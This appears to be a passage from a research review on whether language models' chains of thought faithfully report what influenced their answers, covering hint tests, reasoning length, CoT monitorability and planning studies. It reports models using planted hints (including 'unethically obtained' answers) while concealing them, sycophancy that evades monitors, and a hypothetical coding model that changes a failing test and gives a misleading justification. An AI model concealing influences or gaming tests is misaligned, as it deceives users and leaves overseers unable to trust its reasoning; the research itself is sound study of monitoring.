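| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MATH-500 | 2% | 87% | 86% |

Both models acknowledged equations far more often than plain answers. Going from two operations to four made GPT-4o acknowledge equations more often on two of the three sets, but didn't do so for Gemini on any of them. The researchers say that acknowledgement of equations exceeds 80% on GSM-Hard and MATH-500, but this is true only of Gemini. They didn't test whether the models could do the calculations in one pass, so the results don't show that the models had to write them out.

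The percentages also cover all responses, including those in which the hint made no difference. GPT-4o solved 79% of the MATH-500 problems without a hint and 86% with a plain hint, so there was usually no influence to report. The hint made more difference on AIME, where it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18% to 48%, but the model acknowledged it only 4% of the time. At least a quarter of its responses must therefore have depended on the hint without mentioning it. When the prompt instead presented the answer as restricted data left in by mistake, accuracy rose to 71% and the model acknowledged the hint 3% of the time.

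Gemini, at least, acknowledged hints more often when they were wrong. On GSM-Hard, it acknowledged a plain answer from the professor 63% of the time when the answer was wrong and 11% when it was right. A wrong answer conflicts with the model's own working, and the model has to deal with that conflict somewhere, whereas a right answer fits the working and needs no explanation.

### Whether harder questions bring more openness

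Young used 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from the hardest part of GPQA. All 12 models were more accurate on MMLU, so the data could be used to compare acknowledgement on easier and harder questions, but the paper gives acknowledgement rates only for the two sets combined. Chen and colleagues compared the sets and found that both of their models acknowledged hints less often on GPQA.

Young's figures allow an indirect comparison of easier and harder tasks, because the same questions are easier for a more accurate model. The six most accurate models answered between 85% and 91% of the questions correctly and acknowledged hints 78% of the time on average. The other six answered between 68% and 79% correctly and acknowledged hints 60% of the time on average. If difficulty made models acknowledge hints more often, we would expect the less accurate group to have the higher rate. However, the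 models also differ in training, and OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the less accurate six, acknowledged hints 81% of the time, one of the highest rates.

Difficulty seems to affect whether models follow a hint at all. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer, it followed complex hints about half as often, while its use of simple hints hardly changed. Apparently, a model is more likely to work out a complex hint when it can't solve the problem.

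### The kind of hint and the model's training

The kind of hint mattered in Young's test too. Models acknowledged the hint 35.5% of the time when it was a claim about their own earlier answer, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. All three hints state the answer, so the amount of reasoning needed to use them can't explain the difference. Young suggests that models may have learned in training to point out ethical violations, and that admitting to social pressure may conflict with training to reason independently.

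Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, also found large differences between models on such hints. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 43.8 percentage points when the hint was unethically obtained information. They criticise earlier work for automatically counting a chain of thought as faithful when the model keeps its correct answer, because many models don't mention the hint in those cases either. But if the hint had no effect, leaving it out doesn't misdescribe how the model reached its answer, though a monitor might still want to know that someone had tried to influence the model.

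Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3 at successive stages of its training, using 100 questions that every version could usually answer. After learning from examples of reasoning, the model followed simple hints 19% of the time and concealed this in 43% of those cases. When it was open about the hint, it often wrote that its own calculation gave C but that it would choose B because the metadata listed B. After further training on comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed hints less often (15%) but concealed them more (57%), typically by giving a new argument for the hinted answer. Reinforcement learning then reduced the rate of following hints to 10% without significantly changing the rate of concealment.

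After reinforcement learning, 76% of the chains of thought that counted as concealing the hint still mentioned the block of data that contained it. Some discussed a success rate from that block instead of the planted answer. A careful reader could have noticed that the model was paying attention to the wrong thing.

Finally, the result depends on which text the researcher reads. Young searched for keywords and found that models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, users who see only the answer would learn much less about what influenced it.

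### When influence and acknowledgement come apart

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested whether reasoning that affects the answer is also more likely to mention a hint. They compared three kinds of model:

- *Instruction-tuned* models, which developers train to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length.
- Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.
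- *Distilled* models, which learned to reason by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

The questions came from five sets, including common-sense questions, law school admission tests and GPQA. The researchers mostly chose sets on which written reasoning had helped little in earlier work. They recorded the model's preferred answer before it reasoned, then measured the probability it gave to its final answer after each step.

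Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. They started out less certain and often corrected a mistake. Their confidence tended to rise sharply near the end of the reasoning, often at the last step. Instruction-tuned models often reached similar accuracy without relying much on their reasoning, and their confidence usually stayed flat, except on harder sets such as GPQA. Reasoning models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to switch to the right one.

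The researchers then added a professor's opinion or a tag with an answer, and looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. They expected that if the chain of thought didn't mention the hint, the model would already be confident in the hinted answer before it started writing. This was true of the reasoning models but not of two distilled ones. In those two, confidence in the hinted answer grew as the model reasoned, so the reasoning seems to have led the model to that answer even though the text never mentioned the hint.

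Conversely, written reasoning can be right about a hint even when it has little effect on the answer. When QwQ-32B acknowledged a hint on GPQA, its confidence in the hinted answer was high from the beginning and hardly changed.

The distilled models are a good test of the strong claim because they depended most on their reasoning. They still didn't mention hints that had changed their answers. But the confidence curves are averages, and they don't show which part of the text raised confidence. Finding that out would have required altering individual steps, as Jia and Mu did.

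### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The usual test counts such chains as unfaithful, and at least 80% of the chains from their three small models failed it. But when they replaced the failing chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the text had evidently contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

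They also argue that if a chain omits the hint only because it is a short summary, another chain for the same question might include it. They generated 128 chains per question and measured *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. If *n* chains switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, then for each question

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

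where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Taking more chains made little difference when the hint was a metadata tag or a black square beside the answer.

A model can score high while rarely mentioning the hint. If it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains for each question, 16 chains would be enough to reach 0.89. A user normally sees one chain, which would not mention the hint 87% of the time.

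Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure might only pick out chains of thought that mention the hint by luck. They reply that luck should have raised the scores for every kind of hint. But if a model mentions a metadata tag once in a thousand chains, 16 attempts would raise the score only to about 1.6%, which would look like almost no increase. The results could therefore arise because models mention some hints more often than others, even if there is no difference between incompleteness and unfaithfulness.

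Their judge was also unreliable. Compared with human labels, 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught 31% of the real mentions. False reports particularly affect faithful@*k*, because the chance of at least one grows with every extra chain. The researchers repeated the tests that replaced or removed reasoning, using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

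Their better evidence comes from separating two effects of a hint. They measured the *direct effect* by adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the reasoning the model had written without it. They measured the *indirect effect* by removing the hint from the prompt but inserting the reasoning the model had written with it. The indirect effect was often substantial even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata tags, which state the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares.

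Leaving a hint out of the written reasoning can mislead readers even when the hint affected the answer by shaping that reasoning. Suppose a hospital asks a model to check a diagnosis, and the file includes a consultant's opinion. The model agrees with the consultant and lists the symptoms that fit, without mentioning the opinion. If the opinion changed the model's answer, the hospital may think it has two independent judgements when it has only one. Every explanation leaves out some details, but hint tests count only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Apart from chance switches, the omitted hint decided the answer in those cases.

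*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. "Incompleteness" may be a fairer description of an omission, but a doctor who reads the reasoning still needs to know about the consultant.

### Hint tests on recent models

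A hint test gives no information about a model that ignores hints. Newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. In the experiment by Dhoot and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all followed simple hints more often than chance. Anthropic therefore overstated the change when it wrote, in its reports on several recent models, that its own tests had become uninformative because the models ignored hints.

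The tests therefore still work, but their results are harder to interpret. If a model rarely switches to the hinted answer, its acknowledgement rate may rest on a handful of cases. Several companies now show only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned. Researchers also can't assume that a hint that was complex for one model is complex for the next. Claude Opus 4.8 could already decode most multiplication hints in one pass. GPT-6 Astra can follow ten lookups without writing, so it could probably use many of the hints that earlier models had to work out in writing.

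## Whether longer reasoning is more faithful

Length is the easiest sense of "deliberative" to measure, because a researcher only has to count tokens. Evidence is mixed on whether models write more when a task needs more steps, which would make length a good substitute for the other two senses. Evidence is also mixed on whether longer reasoning gives a better account of those steps, which would make length a practical guide to faithfulness.

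### Length and difficulty

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied mazes, whose difficulty they could calculate exactly by counting the operations A* needed to solve each one. A* is a standard algorithm that finds a path by repeatedly extending the most promising route so far. The researchers then trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example included a full record of A*'s search, so the model learned to write out a search before giving its route.

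Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes. On new mazes of this kind, the model found a correct route 80% of the time and tended to write longer searches when A* needed more operations. On mazes in the style of an earlier project, Searchformer, the length of its searches had no visible relationship to difficulty. The model solved only 5 of 100 open grids without walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

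Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their results do show that length doesn't always increase with difficulty. But the open grids are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model could solve hardly any of them, so its long searches there mostly show what it writes when it can't solve a problem. The researchers also inferred a weak correlation from how few of the model's searches were about as long as A*'s, but a model whose searches were always twice as long as A*'s would correlate perfectly. And their model was trained to copy searches, whereas reasoning models learn mostly from rewards for right answers.

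Reasoning length seems to track difficulty better in those models. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.57 within a task and 0.97 across seven tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found similar results for two GPT-OSS models on six tasks, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and about 0.89 across them. The models also wrote more for harder arithmetic, such as adding three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons.

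However, the time people take isn't a count of the steps they need, partly because it includes reading. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that question length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, and had to remove this effect before comparing people with models. The models in Hu and Wang's study wrote the most on short stories that called for an intuitive judgement of cause, which presumably takes fewer serial steps than the logic problems they also solved. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found, using made-up words, no general match between people's response times and the number of tokens models wrote. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a fair guide to difficulty on common kinds of reasoning problem, but not on every task.

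### What comparisons of length can show

Comparisons between tasks can't show that length makes reasoning more faithful, because tasks also differ in how many steps they need and how much the model already knows. If a model writes 2,000 tokens about an algebra problem and 200 about a film review, and its reasoning about the algebra is more faithful, those differences may explain the result rather than the extra length.

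Comparing several attempts at one problem keeps the task the same, but the model still determines how much it writes. An attempt may be long because the model made an early mistake and had to find it, and that mistake might also affect how faithful the reasoning is. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared attempts this way, but for accuracy rather than faithfulness. On some competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning to a peak and then fell. On multiplication, length made no difference to accuracy when the numbers were small, because the model was always right, and hardly any when they were very large, because it was almost always wrong.

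Changing a model's effort setting gives better grounds for a causal claim, since the model and the questions stay the same. But the setting has to change the length of the reasoning, as it did for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In Hu and Wang's experiment, moving from low to high effort barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic. The setting may also change which answers the model gives. Such an experiment shows the effect of the setting, and length is only one way the setting could affect faithfulness.

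### Reasoning effort and monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the largest comparison of effort settings, a study with 13 evaluations. Some plant a cue and test whether a monitor can tell that the cue changed the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which of a few known solutions the model followed, or detect whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

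The study's main measure is called g-mean². According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), it is simply

true positive rate × true negative rate.

Suppose a monitor reads 200 chains of thought, and a hint changed the answer in 100 of them. The monitor correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 10 of the others. Its true positive rate is 0.8, its true negative rate is 0.9, and its score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flagged every chain would score 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flagged half the chains at random would score about 0.25. With real hints, researchers also have to account for answers that would have changed without the hint. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to noise.

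OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every test, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. However, models were very hard to monitor on one test of sycophancy.

OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range, and ran each at several effort settings. For a large model at low effort, there was generally a smaller model that did about as well at higher effort and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly worse performance that come with switching to the smaller model a *monitorability tax*. The result fits the finding that stronger models can do more without a chain of thought. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The comparisons also change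 both the model and the length of its reasoning, so they can't show that length alone made the smaller models easier to monitor.

In another experiment, OpenAI asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors did better when they could read both the model's reply and its reasoning about the follow-up, especially if its original reasoning effort had been low. The reply alone helped less. The new reasoning came after the original answer, so it couldn't have influenced that answer. Longer reasoning may therefore help monitors partly because it gives them more to read, and not because the answer depends on it more.

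### Predicting behaviour and describing reasons

A monitor can predict behaviour correctly from reasoning that isn't faithful. Suppose a programming model has to make a failing test pass. It writes that the test is annoying, then gives a long technical argument for changing the test instead of the program. A monitor may correctly conclude from the first remark that the model is cheating, even though the argument misrepresents why the model changed the test. Reasoning can also be accurate but leave out the influence the monitor is meant to detect, as in the medical example. A longer chain gives a model more chances to mention something revealing, which raises monitorability whether or not the rest is true.

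In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness and monitorability separately. They trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to write less when solving competition mathematics problems. One method cut off any response that exceeded a limit, another rewarded the model for matching a length given in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct answers that were shorter than the model's other attempts. They measured faithfulness by how much a model's reasoning improved other models' predictions of its answers to similar cases, a measure that Mayne and colleagues had introduced.

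This gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. One method shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and roughly halved its gain, from 38.4% to about 21%. Another method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, yet raised its gain from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across the settings, the change in the gain correlated at only 0.46 with the change in length, but at 0.87 with the change in consistency, meaning how often the model gave the same answer to the same question.

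Olmo3-7B's predictions about diabetes show how this happened. Before training, it predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for about 1% of the others, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training, with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, its reasoning still gave glucose as the main risk factor, but it predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half of runs for those with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The gain for this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

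Much of the loss therefore comes from a change in the model's decisions, which no explanation could have made predictable. The reasoning also became somewhat less informative in cases where a changed detail led to a different answer.

Monitorability held up better. When models adjusted their advice to suit a user's views, a monitor's scores for detecting this fell by no more than 0.08. Even the shortest chains usually included a sentence about the user's politics, which was enough to reveal the influence. The researchers also gave the models medical questions with a misleading remark, such as that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer. With a target of 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a fall from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

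The shorter chains obscured the remark's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often argued for the suggested answer on clinical grounds alone. When it gave that answer, the monitor judged that it had ignored the remark in 40% of cases, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often cited its colleagues but presented them as agreeing with its own conclusion.

Qwen3-4B also provides the best evidence that length itself matters. The researchers ran the same trained model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and monitorability on the medical questions was worse with the two shorter targets. But the number of tokens doesn't explain the differences between models. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more tokens than one version of Qwen3-8B did, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. The drop in monitorability correlated (0.68) with how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to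 the original model's. A 500-token limit may remove nothing from a model that normally takes 300 tokens to reach a diagnosis, but it forces a model that normally takes 3,000 to leave out most of its reasoning.

### Where in the chain steps stop mattering

A long chain of thought could also be less faithful if its later steps contributed nothing. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such a decline in three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

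- *Dyck-n*: the model keeps track of open brackets and names the next closing bracket.
- *PrOntoQA*: the model reasons about made-up categories, using rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus".
- GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems.

For each example, they introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and measured how sure the model still was of the correct answer. For this they used *logits*, the network's raw scores for possible next tokens. They took the highest score of any correct token, subtracted the highest score of any other token, and divided by the typical spread of that model's scores so that they could compare models. If this margin is LD_clean with the original reasoning and LD_corrupt with the error, their measure is

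100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

For example, if an error reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the error barely changed the margin, and a negative score means it made the model more confident in the correct answer. The measure therefore tests whether the model's answer depends on a step, but not whether that step describes the model's computation.

Ye and colleagues define the *reasoning horizon* as the step, excluding the first, where an error has the largest average effect. The table shows where it fell.

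| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The researchers conclude that steps stop mattering after 70% to 85% of the chain, but only three of the nine horizons fall in that range. Two others are at the last step, so there are no later steps that could matter less. The definition also guarantees that a horizon will be found, because any set of averages has a highest value. Deleting the rest of the chain creates another problem, which the researchers acknowledge. A late error may have little effect because the earlier correct steps were already enough to give the answer, even if the model would normally have used the later step.

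For whole chains, Llama and DeepSeek scored about 96 on GSM8K, meaning that errors almost eliminated the margin. On PrOntoQA, DeepSeek scored 84 and Llama only 21. Gemma scored −52 there while getting 99% of the questions right, so errors in its reasoning increased its confidence in the correct answer. PrOntoQA had the longest chains of the three tasks, so answers didn't reliably depend more on longer chains.

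Jia and Mu also found that an error's effect depended on its position. But neither experiment compares a long chain with a short one for the same problem. Even if the last quarter of every chain had no effect on the answer, a longer chain could still have more steps that did.

### Unfaithful steps and uncertainty

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured whether each step depends on the earlier steps it logically should. Suppose a model writes that three boxes hold 24 apples, that 19 are left after removing 5 rotten ones, and that 19 apples at £2 each cost £38. The last step requires the 19 but not the 24. If hiding the first step changes how likely the model is to write £38, the model is relying on information that the last step doesn't logically require.

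Another language model first worked out which earlier steps each step needs. The researchers then calculated

unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂),

where *D*₁ is how much the model's prediction of a step changes when it loses the earlier steps it doesn't need, and *D*₂ is how much it changes again when it also loses those it does need. To check the measure, they gave a model its own earlier answer, said that an expert had endorsed it, and told the model not to mention this. On a set of mathematics problems, the unfaithfulness of the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0%.

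Across five models and three sets of questions, this score was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Some of this correlation may come from how the score is defined. If the necessary steps already make the model certain, the other steps cannot add to that certainty, so *D*₁ must be close to zero. The correlation also weakened, and sometimes reversed, for steps further from the answer. The score for a whole chain had no clear relationship with uncertainty about the answer, and neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right.

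Uncertainty is one sign that a question is hard for a model, so these results don't suggest that difficulty makes the final step more faithful. Longer chains weren't consistently more faithful either. Qwen3-30B wrote about 390 tokens on questions that required combining facts from several articles, and the unfaithfulness of its whole chains averaged 26%. It wrote about 600 tokens on the mathematics set, where unfaithfulness averaged 18%, and about 930 on a harder mathematics set, where it averaged 20%. These figures compare different tasks, so they don't show whether writing more on any one task would help or harm faithfulness.

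Liu and colleagues also distinguish efficiency from brevity. They call a chain inefficient if much of the model's dependence on earlier steps occurs in steps that don't lead to the answer. A short chain can therefore be inefficient, and a model that follows a long detour can describe it faithfully. When they removed all the steps that don't lead to the answer and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten cases.

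### Longer explanations after the answer

Siegel and colleagues also tested the length of explanations in their experiment with inserted words, which covered 75 models from 13 families. They told the instruction-tuned models how long to make their explanations, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". The questions and models stayed the same, so the length instruction caused any differences between these conditions.

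Their measure, the *phi-CCT*, is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each inserted word, whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Let *a* be the number of words that changed the answer and appeared in the explanation, *b* the number that changed it but didn't appear, *c* the number that appeared without changing it, and *d* the number that did neither. Then

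φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. The table compares short and long explanations in this invented case.

| Explanation | Mentions words that mattered | Mentions words that didn't | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 of 20 (40%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 0.14 |
| Long | 18 of 20 (90%) | 588 of 980 (60%) | 0.09 |

The long explanations mention more than twice as many of the inserted words that changed the answer, but they also mention most of the words that didn't. They score lower because few inserted words change the answer, so the words they wrongly mention far outnumber the extra ones they correctly mention. If half of the inserted words had changed the answer and the percentages mentioned had stayed the same, both kinds of explanation would have scored 0.35.

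Siegel and colleagues found this trade-off in Qwen2.5-72B. Its concise explanations seemed more faithful by the phi-CCT, especially on a common-sense test where only 1.4% of the insertions changed the model's answer. They therefore proposed a second measure, *F-AUROC*, which combines the results for all the length instructions and doesn't depend on how rare the important words are. It runs from 0.5, when mentions carry no information about which words mattered, to 1.

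Larger models also did better on this measure. When Qwen2.5 models answered first and explained afterwards, the larger ones could mention more of the words that affected their answer without mentioning more of the words that didn't. Asking a given model for a longer explanation mostly made it mention more of both. A long explanation is therefore more useful to a user who wants to know everything that might have affected a decision, though a short one may be better for learning what did affect it.

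However, the test inserts only adjectives and adverbs, and it counts a word as mentioned wherever it appears, even if the model calls it irrelevant. Longer explanations have more room for such dismissals, so some of the apparent loss of selectivity may come from models correctly ruling words out.

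## Self-reports on planning tasks

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Although it is the usual example of a deliberative task, self-reports about it may not be especially faithful, because a model can plan without writing anything, and a written plan need not describe how the model found it.

Suppose four blocks are on a table. Block C sits on A, and D sits on B. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top, and the model may move one uncovered block at a time. The shortest solution takes four moves:

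1. Move D to the table.
2. Move C to the table.
3. Put B on C.
4. Put A on B.

If the model put B straight onto C once D was out of the way, the whole solution would take six moves, because C is still on top of A and the model would have to take B and C off again. This alternative is tempting because it builds part of the tower in two moves.

Anyone can check that the four moves work, but the moves don't show how the model found them. A faithful report would include whether the model considered putting B on C early and, if so, why it rejected that option (it would bury A), as well as the order in which it made its decisions. The model may have chosen the last move first and worked backwards, even though it lists the moves from first to last. Or it may have recalled the solution to a similar puzzle without considering alternatives, in which case a claim that it rejected one would be false.

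### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using the same method that traced Claude's addition of 36 and 59, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

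When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with an animal. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, for instance, Claude wrote "a lone white rabbit".

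Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or Claude may not always plan. Still, the injection experiments are good evidence that Claude can choose a word in advance and write towards it.

None of this planning appeared in the text. If a user asked Claude why it wrote that the hunger was "like" something, it could cite vivid imagery without mentioning the rhyme it had planned. The researchers didn't ask Claude to report its plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude could have.

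### How common unwritten planning is

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's internal states differ between lines ending in one word, such as "sick", and lines ending in another, such as "pain", and added this difference at the end of the first line. The models then tended to use the new rhyme, and also changed the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

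Other researchers have found much less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to that word. In one simple test, a model must continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". To choose "an", it must already represent "accountant". Among five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, planned consistently in this way, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an".

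The same models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger ones switch to a new rhyme, but the line a model then wrote led up to that rhyme no better than its original line did. The models mostly seemed to look back for the rhyme as they neared the end of the line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether language models use the information about a coming rhyme that is present in their internal state at the line break. In the largest models from three families, a probe could read the rhyme at that point. When the researchers replaced the internal state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

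This explains much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues could redirect every model at the last word of the first line, but only two, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, responded strongly at the line break. Changing a model's state at that last word, such as "sick", is a little like changing the word, so even a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would end up with a different one. Changing the state between that word and the rhyme gives better evidence of planning, and the studies still differ on those results.

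A model can also plan inconsistently within one task. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had chosen "habit" in advance. The same model did sometimes plan when writing short programs. One program had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. As the model wrote a comma, its network already contained a feature for the "1" that would later specify the second item. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the "1".

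A model can plan a few words ahead in a single pass, so planning isn't always deliberative in the sense of needing written steps. These studies looked for plans inside networks and didn't test whether the models could report them. Researchers could test this by copying a conversation at the line break, then having the model finish the poem in one copy and name the word it was going to end on in the other. If injecting "green" in both copies changed the report as well as the poem, the report would depend on the same state as the plan. The model might still name the word by working out the line from scratch, though Binder and colleagues found that models can do this only for short answers.

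### Agents' stated reasons and their actions

An *agent* is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a game or a computer system. Researchers can compare its actions with what it wrote beforehand.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, the forced choice almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

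The rest of the reasoning may therefore make the model seem more undecided than it was. But the early reasoning did affect the choice. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and when the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced choice followed the transplanted text. A forced choice may also show only which move the model is leaning toward, and that could have changed if the model had later found a problem.

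Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model chose to walk into a wall. When they asked it separately about that direction, it correctly said the way was blocked. Three examples are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can describe its situation correctly and still act in a way that contradicts that description.

Poker allows a more detailed comparison because an agent can state both its decision and the rule behind it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and examined whether they did what they said they would do and whether their stated decisions followed from their reasoning.

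The models almost always took the action they had announced. When they had to label their decision explicitly, their action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program searched ordinary prose for the decision, the rate appeared to be 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, but the program often picked up an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. As in the card-sorting experiment with people, these results show only that the announcements were accurate, not that the reasons given for them were.

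Haiku's reasoning was less reliable. Wang had it estimate its chance of winning, state the *pot odds* (the lowest chance of winning at which paying to stay in is worthwhile), restate the betting rule and then decide. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The rule it had just restated was to raise when the chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than five percentage points, but Haiku only called, explaining that the hand was of "marginal strength".

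In 33.4% of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, Haiku made reasonable estimates and stated the right rule, but its decision didn't follow from them. It was too cautious in 99.5% of these cases. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The restated rule therefore wasn't a full account of how Haiku decided. The remark about marginal strength may have been closer to the truth, although it contradicted the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner made this kind of error much less often.

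Both experiments concern one decision at a time, so they don't show whether an agent that writes a 20-step plan can accurately explain why it chose that plan over another.

### Written plans and the search behind them

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus block-stacking problems, which can be made harder by adding blocks. The group tested the models with and without worked examples of the reasoning. The examples helped meaningfully only on the narrowest sets of problems. The models could evidently imitate a written procedure without learning a method that worked more widely. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models plan.

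The group turned to mazes to check written reasoning step by step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write an A* search and then a route, as in the study by Palod and colleagues. A program replayed each search and marked it invalid at the first mistake, such as exploring a wall.

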